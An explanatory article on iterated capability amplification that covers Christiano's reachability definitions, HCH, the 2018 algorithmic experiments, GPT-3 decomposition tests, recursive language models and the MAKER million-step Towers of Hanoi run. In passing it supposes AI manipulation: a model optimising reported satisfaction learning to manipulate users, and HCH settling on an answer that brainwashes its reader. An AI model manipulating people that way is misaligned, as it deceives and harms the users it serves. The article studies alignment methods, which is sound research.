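# Which skills iterated capability amplification can and cannot reach

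## What capability amplification is and what it means to reach a skill

Capability amplification makes a stronger problem-solver out of a weaker one. It has a person or computer program of limited ability work many times on pieces of a problem, then combines the results into an answer that no single attempt would have produced. Paul Christiano developed the idea in AI safety research from 2016 onwards as a possible way to train machines on tasks that people can neither do nor check unaided. The term also applies loosely to any system that uses many language model calls for one task.

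How far such a method can go is hard to guess from everyday experience. Companies build aircraft that no employee could build alone, but nobody has produced a good violin performance by giving a thousand beginners an hour each.

In Christiano's standard example, which takes about twenty seconds, a person uses a question-answering system, A, to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person first asks A directly, and A replies that it doesn't know. The person then asks A three smaller questions: how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. A answers that solubility is measured by the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and the three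 runs of A together make up the amplified system, A⁺.

A could produce both figures from the start, but it lacked a way to get from the question to them. The person supplied one in the form of a decomposition, which is a division of the task into subtasks together with a rule for combining their answers. A unit is a single person or model call that works on one piece with limited time and context. If A had been unable to give the figure for sugar, the person would have needed a further decomposition to find it, or would have failed.

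None of this requires a person to coordinate the copies. In the simplest design, one copy of A writes a hint and another reads it before answering, so the pair has twice as long to think. In a more elaborate design, a leader can ask other copies questions, and those copies can ask further copies. Messages can also carry pointers (references to material stored elsewhere), so a copy can pass on a whole book without reading it. All of these designs gain ability by taking more time. In Christiano's general statement of the problem, A runs in one second and A⁺ may take a day.

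### Distillation and iteration

A⁺ is slow, and each added layer makes it slower. If every unit may ask ten questions, and each question goes to a unit that may ask ten more, a tree with six levels below the top needs 1,111,111 units. Distillation avoids this growth. Engineers collect questions and A⁺'s answers, then train a single model, B, to give those answers directly. B is about as quick as A was. The person can now work with copies of B, which makes B⁺, and another model can learn to imitate B⁺. Alternating amplification and distillation in this way is called iterated amplification. Each training answer requires only one layer of ten calls, however large the tree that the model replaces.

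*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts even lower, with a model that answers at random. At first the person gets no useful help and answers the easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can give simple answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions by splitting them up, and the model learns those answers too. The person and the model's copies together stay slightly more capable than the model alone, and the model is trained to match them. Each round needs only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the next model has something to learn. The paper's experiment used small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person.

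AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has nearly the same structure. One of its learned functions quickly guesses a good move. A 1,600-step search calls that function repeatedly to find a better move, and training then brings the function's guesses closer to the search's result. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the search as amplification and the training as distillation. One large difference is that a game of Go ends with a winner, which keeps the learned guesses from drifting away from good play. Training on a task such as planning a city's transit system has no such check, and the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits the question and weighs the parts. In the discussion of that essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense better grounded and more likely to be stable.

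Capability amplification is meant for the many tasks where nobody can supply good work to train a model on, or recognise it. A team that wanted to learn transit planning from results would wait ten years for each new data point. It could use a quicker substitute, such as reported user satisfaction, but a model that pursues such a measure hard enough may learn to manipulate the users. Short pieces of human work are easier to collect, since one can pay for fifteen minutes of somebody's thinking, record it and have others judge it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. No person can oversee every detail, but a person can divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. Once the job has been divided far enough, a person can also say whether one line of a log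 file looks suspicious. The method depends on people being able to split a large task and do a very small one.

If a model can learn a hard task from the examples that A⁺ produces, it could also learn the task from human examples, provided people can do it. In that case amplification only saves human labour. The method is mainly useful for tasks for which human examples don't exist.

### Reachability and obstruction

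To say which skills lie within the scheme's power one needs a definition, and Christiano's goes as follows. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. Let 𝒫 be the class of policies that engineers can run cheaply, for instance everything that a ten-layer neural network can compute. Write B ⪰ C if we would be at least as happy with B as with C in any situation likely to arise. Then C is reachable from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒫,

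A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C, with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every link.

Amplifying each policy in the chain gives something at least as good as the next one. The relation is ⪰ rather than = because distillation may lose a little capability each time, and a chain can still work despite that loss. The intermediate policies must belong to 𝒫 because a fast model has to be able to implement each one before the next round begins. The natural starting point is the empty policy ∅, which never produces anything. Its amplification ∅⁺ is whatever people can put together from scratch within the time limit.

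In the solubility example, let B be a model that compares two substances in one go but is otherwise no better than A. If A⁺ handles such comparisons reliably, B is reachable from A in one link. B⁺ can then rank a whole shelf of substances, so a model that ranks shelves is two links from A.

An obstruction divides 𝒫 into a weaker set W and a stronger set S so that no chain crosses from W to S. Formally, A⁺ ⪰ C is false for every A in W and every C in S. An obstruction exists exactly when some policy is unreachable from another. If C is unreachable from A, we can take W to be A and everything reachable from A, and S to be the rest of 𝒫, which includes C. If amplifying some member of W gave a policy at least as good as some member of S, that member of S would be reachable from A and would therefore belong to W. So anyone who claims that a skill is out of reach has to identify an obstruction,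 and anyone who claims that everything is reachable has to show that none exists.

An artificial example shows how a skill can stay out of reach. Suppose that one person's brain encodes a random yes-or-no function f on strings of bits. Others can learn the value of f for a string only by reading the string to that person, at one bit per second, and hearing the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no participant can learn the value of f for a string longer than N bits. Let W be the set of policies that could be built from the answers for strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in W only adds more answers of the same sort, so the result never exceeds what policies in W can do, and a policy that gives f for strings of N + 1 bits stays out of reach after any number of rounds.

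This matters if f encodes something about how to predict the world accurately, because a rival trained by some other method may then have a skill that the amplified system never acquires. If f is noise, any other noise would serve as well. The example also shows that adding more units doesn't always help. If a skill only appears in the second hour, a million units of one hour each can't replace one person with two hours.

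### The ceiling of repeated amplification

Without distillation, repeated amplification builds larger and larger trees of copies of H, where H is a person together with every tool except the model in training. The first amplification, ∅⁺, is H working without help. The second, ∅⁺⁺, is H consulting copies of ∅⁺. Each of those copies is only H at work, so ∅⁺⁺ is a two-level tree of copies of H. The same substitution works at every later round. The tree remains simple to describe, but the computation it requires grows exponentially. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit Ω that further amplification leaves unchanged, Ω⁺ = Ω.

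This limit is very close to a construction called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, without limit. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does any work. The arrangement becomes useful when he answers the questions he can and splits up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that it follows from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. Each copy that receives a lemma does the same, until the statements are simple enough to prove directly.

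Therefore, as long as better helpers never make a worse team, no policy in a chain that starts from ∅ can be better than Ω, and the scheme can't reach any skill that HCH lacks. This makes limits much easier to look for, because a thought experiment is enough. One starts with a hard task, such as the best-known candidate, a textbook on general relativity written by people who have never encountered calculus. One then allows any number of people, gives each a day, and tries to say what every one of them would do.

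The argument leaves some issues unresolved. A commenter asked Christiano whether HCH might settle on an answer that brainwashes the reader into giving the same answer. He replied that H doesn't determine HCH uniquely when questions can lead back to themselves, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. The limit also depends on H. A unit with a day has a different limit from a unit with an hour, and access to a language model already trained on most of what people have written may raise the limit a great deal.

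### The ideal tree, the trained model and the system at work

Discussions of amplification tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether an ideal tree could do the task using any arrangement of small steps, however many it takes. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that this is usually possible, with hard thinking divided into small subtasks that can each be solved by someone who doesn't know the whole. *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, from Ought, a non-profit that made this hypothesis its main project, assumes willing workers who each have about fifteen minutes and the same background knowledge, so the problem becomes one of designing algorithms. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that, in theory, a tree of units, each capable of only a modest calculation, can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve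 in time exponential in the length of the input. The units work out the computer's state at each step, and the answer about a late enough step gives the result.

That theorem means only that the tree can run any such program once somebody has written it. A person who learns a language or a branch of mathematics has no program to follow, and it is an open question whether units that each have fifteen minutes could come up with one.

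A disappointing model doesn't show that the tree is weak, because the model may not learn everything the tree can do. Training copies the tree's answers and discards the decomposition, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model generally won't work through the steps that produced those answers. It may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. It may also learn badly, for instance because the training questions didn't cover the subquestions that the method depends on. Christiano's hunch was that HCH built from a predictor, in which the machine predicts what a person would say after consulting it, would probably fall short of the underlying predictor.

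Run-time amplification uses a system of many calls to do a task, without training on the result. In an early trial, EleutherAI used decomposition to get GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, through arithmetic tasks that it otherwise failed. In the notation above, such a system computes A⁺, or a few more layers, and stops. It has to run the whole tree for every task, and its units don't improve.

When a run-time system succeeds at a task, that is stronger evidence about whether a skill is reachable than when it fails. If a team of model calls does the task reliably, the amplified policy has the skill, and the remaining doubt is whether a single fast model could learn it without losing other skills. If the team fails, that is evidence only against using that model with that decomposition. A better decomposition might have worked, as might more rounds of amplification with training in each round.

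### Bounded tasks and long projects

The solubility question is a bounded task, with a fixed input and a definite end. A long project takes days or more, and its goals, plans and knowledge change along the way. Christiano's definition covers both, since a policy receives a sequence of observations and acts after each, and one way for A⁺ to be better than A is to handle a longer sequence. But most worked examples of decomposition are single questions, and there is reason to expect decomposition to be harder for long projects. In a bounded task, all the information specific to the problem is available at the start, so somebody can direct each unit to the part it needs. Halfway through a project, much of the important information is what people have learned while working on it, and a new unit has only what they wrote down.

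The eight cases below run from one end of this range to the other. The first two are small algorithmic problems and a puzzle of a million steps. We know in advance how to split these, so any failure must lie in the learning or the execution. Books and other very long texts also have a definite end, but no method of splitting them is known in advance. Experiments with people who work ten minutes at a time test the splitting by itself, without machines. The physics textbook and the intuition of a mathematician or a translator call for skills that people take years to acquire, even where the finished product is an ordinary book or page. The last two cases are large software projects and open-ended research by AI agents, where the goal itself can change during the work.

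## Learning algorithms from their smaller steps

Christiano and colleagues ran the first test of iterated amplification in 2018, on problems that already had textbook solutions. They picked five tasks that a short program can split into smaller questions and a computer can mark. In each task, the model receives some data, such as a graph or a list of definitions, and answers questions about it.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
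|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Two runs of half the length, plus one round if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all bit strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
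| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of the graph that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

The data change constantly, so a model can't memorise the answers. It has to learn a procedure that works for any shuffle or graph of up to 64 elements.

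### The training loop

The splitting program, H, stands in for the person, and X is the model in training. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H, so H only has to handle a few thousand questions.

Four processes run in parallel. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records each subquestion and answer. H′ trains on these records. H′ and X together answer a much larger set of questions. X trains on those questions and their final answers, without the intermediate steps.

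Suppose a shuffle of eight elements sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 back to 1, and H wants to know where 1 ends up after five rounds. H asks X where 1 is after two rounds, and X answers 7. H asks where 7 is after two rounds, and X answers 8. H then looks up where one round sends 8 and finds the final answer, 5. X trains to give that answer directly.

Christiano and colleagues call single rounds "primitive questions", and H always gets the right answer to these from the data. H can therefore work out two or three rounds without help, and X learns those first. Once X answers them reliably, H can use it for four to seven rounds, then for eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. H never needs more than two questions to X and one look-up to produce a training answer.

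Some of the splits don't make the question smaller. To find the first vertex on the shortest path from x to y, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y according to X. At first X's answers are noise. But H can check whether two vertices are adjacent, so X learns correct distances of one, and correct answers can then extend to longer distances. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero's search improves on a first guess than to dividing a task into parts.

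### What the 2018 experiment measured

Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model trained on the true answers. X had access to true answers only for the primitive questions, but it solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than the other model. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information.

Supervised learning took tens of millions of true answers from outside the system, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program. Learning how to halve a run of shuffles is much simpler than learning where 63 shuffles lead. However, amplification used about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the system called X and H′ between three and ten times. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answer took about as much computation as learning from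 it.

That saving would matter most if a person split the tasks, but no person did so in these experiments. OpenAI's announcement said that using people would introduce complications and left that to later work. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn messy decompositions from people. They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

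They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up often. They grouped the number of rounds into levels of difficulty (2–3, 4–7, and so on up to 32–63) and gave each level equal weight. If they had drawn the number evenly from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have involved 32 or more rounds and only about 3% would have involved two or three, even though all the harder questions depend on those. For a task such as planning a transit system, someone would have to work out which subquestions matter before training on them.

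### Why accuracy falls with depth

EleutherAI tested decomposition in GPT-3 without any training. It gave the model ten examples and then a new expression to evaluate. In one condition the examples contained only problems and answers, and in the other they also showed the intermediate steps. For instance, (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 became (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, and finally −30.

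| Depth of nesting | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, direct answer | Step-by-step responses with a broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 46.25% |

Decomposition helped at every depth, and its relative advantage grew from about fourfold to about elevenfold. Accuracy still fell steeply, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If every level of nesting had the same 66% chance of being correct, accuracy would be 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. Actual accuracy was lower, so the steps must have become harder. At each step GPT-3 had to copy the rest of the expression, and it made more bracket errors as nesting increased.

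Longer responses also give a model more computation, so as a control, EleutherAI padded the direct problems with spaces to the same length. Accuracy went down slightly, which suggests that the improvement came from the written steps.

In this test GPT-3 wrote all its steps in a single response and could see the whole expression, so it was more like one unit with scratch paper than a tree of units. A second test was closer to a tree, because separate calls split the problem and combined the results. It used a series of functions, each defined from several values of the previous one. Accuracy was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. The number of calls in this test grows exponentially with depth, and so do the opportunities for a mistake.

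The 2018 system had a milder version of the same weakness. At each level, its amplified answers were slightly less accurate than X's answers one level down, because each depended on several of those answers all being right. But X kept training at every level, and the training problems got larger only once X could reproduce 85% of its training answers. GPT-3 had no way to improve between levels. Another remedy, voting among repeated attempts at each step, made it possible to solve the million-step puzzle in the next case.

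EleutherAI's last test used MathQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice word problems. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, about the same as guessing, whether or not it saw worked solutions. These solutions often leave out the step that turns the story into a calculation, such as recognizing that distance is speed times time. They also don't follow any single algorithm, so GPT-3 had no fixed method of splitting problems to copy. GPT-3's failure gives little evidence about current models, but it was a first sign that knowing how to split a problem may be the hard part.

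### A decomposition for every computable problem

In theory, any problem a computer can solve can be split somehow. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a language model with two extra commands. The model uses "call" to pause its current work and open a fresh context containing only a subproblem, and "return" to close that context and pass back only the answer. It can open subproblems within subproblems to any depth, but it reads only the newest open context. Yang et al. call the length of the longest context the local space.

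Let n be the length of the input and S(n) any bound of at least n. The theorem is that a recursive model with local space of order S(n) can solve every problem that a computer can solve in time exp(O(S(n))), where O(S(n)) means at most a constant multiple of S(n). So the model can solve problems whose running time is exponential in the amount it has to read at once.

The proof resembles the argument in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Suppose a Turing machine solves the problem in T steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The recursive model answers three main kinds of question: what state the machine is in after step t, where the head is, and which symbol is in cell p. The first two answers depend only on the state, the head's position and the symbol under the head one step earlier. A cell keeps its symbol unless the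 head was on it. So each question about step t leads to a few questions about step t − 1, and the chain ends at step 0, where the answers are in the input.

Each context has to hold the input, the numbers t and p, and a few short answers. In binary, the step number t takes about log₂ T digits, so a million-step computation needs only 20 digits for it. The whole context is about n + log T long, which gives the bound. Yang and colleagues also show that a transformer of fixed size, the type of network behind current language models, can do the work inside each context.

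This result depends on recursion with no fixed limit on its depth. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence needs an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems. If it saves space by summarising its work and deleting the original, it can solve only the problems that a computer could solve with memory of order S(n). A recursive model with a fixed depth limit does no better. Computer scientists widely believe that a computer can solve strictly more problems in exponential time than with this much memory, though nobody has proved it.

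The theorem also shows that no system combining models and tools in more elaborate ways can do more with the same space per call, as long as the tools stay within the same limits of time and space.

### Finding a decomposition and paying for it

This proof also starts from a program that already solves the problem. Its subquestions, such as which symbol is in cell 4,096 after step 900,000, don't help anyone who is still looking for a method. The rule for halving a run of shuffles, by contrast, rests on an insight about the task. The theorem guarantees that every solvable problem has subquestions like the one about cell 4,096, but it doesn't show how to find subquestions that rest on such an insight.

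Another difference from factored cognition is that every unit receives the full input, since the local space can't be smaller than n. This form of recursion therefore doesn't help when the problem doesn't fit in one context, so systems that make recursive calls over long texts also need a way to fetch passages.

The same questions about early steps come up repeatedly, and the upper bound on the number of calls grows as 4ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. By that bound, a 20-step computation could take on the order of a trillion calls. Storing each answer for reuse reduces the total time to exp(O(S(n))), but the basic recursive model doesn't store answers, and exponential time is still impractical for large problems.

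Distillation can't always remove the need for a large computation either. A model that reasons in one sequence of polynomial length can only solve problems that need polynomial time, and some problems provably need exponential time. The ideal tree can compute the answers to those problems, but no such model can learn to give them all directly, so no policy in 𝒫 has the skill. This limit didn't affect the five tasks of 2018 because each has a fast algorithm for X to discover.

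### Training models to make the calls

Yang and colleagues also trained models to use recursion on two tasks. One was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false in a way that meets a list of conditions. In one puzzle, scientists decide whether to join a project. Alice must join if Carol does, Carol must join if Alice does, at least one of them must join, and they can't both join. The model opens a new context to test the case where Alice joins. This leads to a contradiction, so the context returns "no". The model then tests the case where Alice stays out, gets another "no", and answers that the puzzle has no solution.

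The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on examples of this procedure generated by a standard solver. It got 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which have more conditions than any it trained on, it scored 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Much larger models given only a prompt stayed near 50% on the hard puzzles, but they had no training on the procedure, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of practice. The test had 100 hard puzzles, so the 64% is uncertain by about nine points either way.

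The other task, which gives a cleaner comparison, is to decide whether the player to move on a 4 × 4 Go board can force a win. Three copies of a small network were trained on proofs from the same solver. One saw each proof as a single long text, one could erase finished parts and keep summaries, and one used recursive calls. On new positions of the same sort, the recursive model reproduced the full proof in 91.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for the long-text model and 71.0% for the summary model. When the test proofs were longer than those in training, the recursive model scored 38.5%, the long-text model 1.0% and the summary model 5.6%. The recursive model had to read at most 54 tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) at once, compared with 16,356 for the long-text model.

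The longer proofs run through 316 contexts on average, so a score of 38.5%, though far below 91.8%, would correspond to getting about 99.7% of contexts right if errors were independent. The same calculation applies to GPT-3's brackets, where the steps were much less accurate and there were far fewer of them.

A solver supplied all the splits in these two experiments, as the program did in 2018. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn and carry out a known decomposition, which is easier than discovering one.

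### Longer problems than those in training

The model with the long text did badly on longer proofs, even though it had the same information and more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), evaluated modulo 10. They trained two networks of the same design on the same calculations. One read the whole record of the calculation so far, and the other read only the context of the current subproblem.

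With enough data, both networks were almost perfect on new expressions from the same source. The researchers then trained both networks on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the recursive network scored 99.3% and the other scored 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, they scored 76.4% and 9.7%, and the lower score is about what guessing a digit would give. Some of the recursive network's errors on these longest calculations came from single contexts that were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, it scored 85.0%.

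Yang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the full record contains shortcuts, and they tested this by planting some. In one design, a subproblem deep in the calculation has the value z, and the final step adds a number to z⁴, modulo 10. During training, that number always makes the total equal z. If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which is 1 modulo 10, and the number to add is 2. A network with access to the full record can copy the 3 and skip the sum. When the researchers changed the added number in the test, that network still answered z in 92.7% of cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive network, which had no access to z at the final step, was right in 87.3%.

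Across six such designs, the network with the full record scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive one between 86.0% and 99.7%. The tests were designed to hide each shortcut from the recursive network, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary data. The theoretical guarantee is also narrow. A recursive model that has learned to answer a subproblem will answer it the same way inside any larger problem, but the guarantee doesn't cover subproblems the model has never seen.

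The 2018 iterated amplification system discarded the decomposition, so X could learn a quicker method of its own, which Christiano and colleagues counted as an advantage. But a model trained this way can also learn a method that works only for problems like those in training. The 2018 tests wouldn't have revealed this, since they used the same range of problem sizes as the training. Run-time amplification is safer in this respect because it keeps the decomposition tree.

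### Training on answers that a model has checked

A model can also train on its own amplified answers without decomposing the problem. It attempts a problem many times, a checker picks out the correct attempts, and the model trains on those. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) measures how much a model can improve this way in a small language for transforming strings. Generating problems together with their solutions in this language takes little compute, and checking an answer exactly takes almost none, but working back from a problem to a solution is hard for the model. No larger model or person takes part, so any gain has to come from the loop of attempting, checking and training.

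Training raised the level the model could reach over the rounds, but the gains didn't accelerate. In every training run, the original model overtook the trained one once both could make enough attempts per problem. Training had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed to find solutions it could already find.

Amplification here consists only of repeated attempts and a check, so the result doesn't carry over directly to schemes that split problems. In the 2018 experiment, the splitting program provided a way to build an answer X lacked from answers it had, which X could not have got by sampling.

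## A puzzle of a million steps solved without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. For an even number of disks, a simple rule gives every move. On odd-numbered turns, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, going from the third back to the first. On even-numbered turns, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, the small one goes to the second peg, the large one goes to the third, and the small one moves on top of it.

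*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It used a small language model that would almost certainly have failed alone. MAKER is a case of run-time amplification, since the model didn't train on the results. It largely overcomes the problem seen in EleutherAI's tests of GPT-3, where accuracy fell as steps accumulated, but it helps much less with finding the steps.

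### The dispute over single models

The puzzle had become a well-known test a few months earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave it to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost every time, but its accuracy was close to zero from 8 disks (255 moves) upwards. Other models' accuracy collapsed similarly. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

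Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test mostly measured whether models would write out long lists. At about ten tokens per move, the models' limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. But models also failed at 8 disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that they were cutting their lists short before reaching the limit. One published response broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

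Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation based on length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per puzzle size, it still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. In most trials they made legal moves but shifted disks back and forth indefinitely. Following the rule above can't produce such a loop, so these copies weren't following it.

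Another puzzle in the original study involved pairs of people crossing a river, but its rules made it impossible to solve with six or more pairs and a boat for three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

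Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and the programs suggest that the models knew how to solve the Towers of Hanoi. But Gemini still failed with shorter requests, and the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested still failed when given the algorithm. These models, all from the first half of 2025, couldn't reliably carry out a method hundreds of times, even if they knew it.

### How errors compound

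*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can't repair mistakes, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Its chance of success falls to s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. A gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps thus multiplies the length by ten. This is one way that measured time horizons could grow exponentially while scores on short tests level off. To have an even chance at the 20-disk puzzle, a model needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million steps.

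To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

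This is worse than a constant error rate would predict. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a perfect record, and it fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Larger models had the same weakness. Reasoning models didn't, and they also completed much longer tasks in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

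### One move per call, and a vote on each move

In MAKER, each unit makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no record of anything earlier. The unit replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a program extracts and puts into the next unit's prompt. The system is a chain of a million units rather than a tree.

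Units still make errors with shorter contexts, so several attempt each move. MAKER collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then accepts that answer's move and position.

The third part of the system discards suspicious replies before the vote. MAKER rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and requests a new one. At step 539,011, for example, one reply treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. That left three apparently legal moves where the rule allows only one, and the reply kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. The format check requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal, so the vote has to catch illegal moves.

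### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose that a reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and turn every right vote in it into a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the same ratio holds for the total chances of winning and losing. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all s moves right is

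(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

If p = 0.999 and s = 1,048,575, then without voting (k = 1) the formula reduces to pˢ, and the chance of a perfect solution is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. With k = 2, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a million, so the chance of a perfect solution over a million moves is about 35%. With k = 3, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9%.

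| Lead required (k) | 90% of replies right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote multiplies the chance of an error on each move by roughly (1−p)/p, which is about a thousandth when p is 0.999. A task a thousand times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. A 30-disk puzzle takes over a billion moves, and k = 4 would give a 99.9% chance of solving it. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

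This only works if the pieces are small. Let m be the number of moves that each call has to produce and c the cost of producing one move. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c · s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)).

The factor pᵐ⁻¹ in the denominator makes long replies expensive, because a reply of m moves can win the vote only if every move is right. With p = 0.999 and a 95% target for the whole puzzle, solving it in calls of 1,000 moves costs nearly twice as much as using one call per move. Calls of 10,000 moves raise the cost about 15,000 times, since only about one reply in 22,000 would be correct. This estimate favors long replies, since it assumes that accuracy per move stays the same however much the model has already written.

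### The run and its most difficult move

Because the correct sequence is known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure each model's error rate on a random sample of moves before paying for the full run. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a smaller model without a separate reasoning stage, had by far the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. Error rates stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, unlike in earlier tests that gave a single model the whole puzzle. In those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

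For gpt-4.1-mini and a 95% chance of success, the formula gave k = 3, which is enough as long as the error rate is below about 0.36%. About one in a thousand replies of normal length was wrong. With at least three replies for every move, the run needed more than 3.1 million calls. MAKER got every move right. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, so the later rounds needed few calls.

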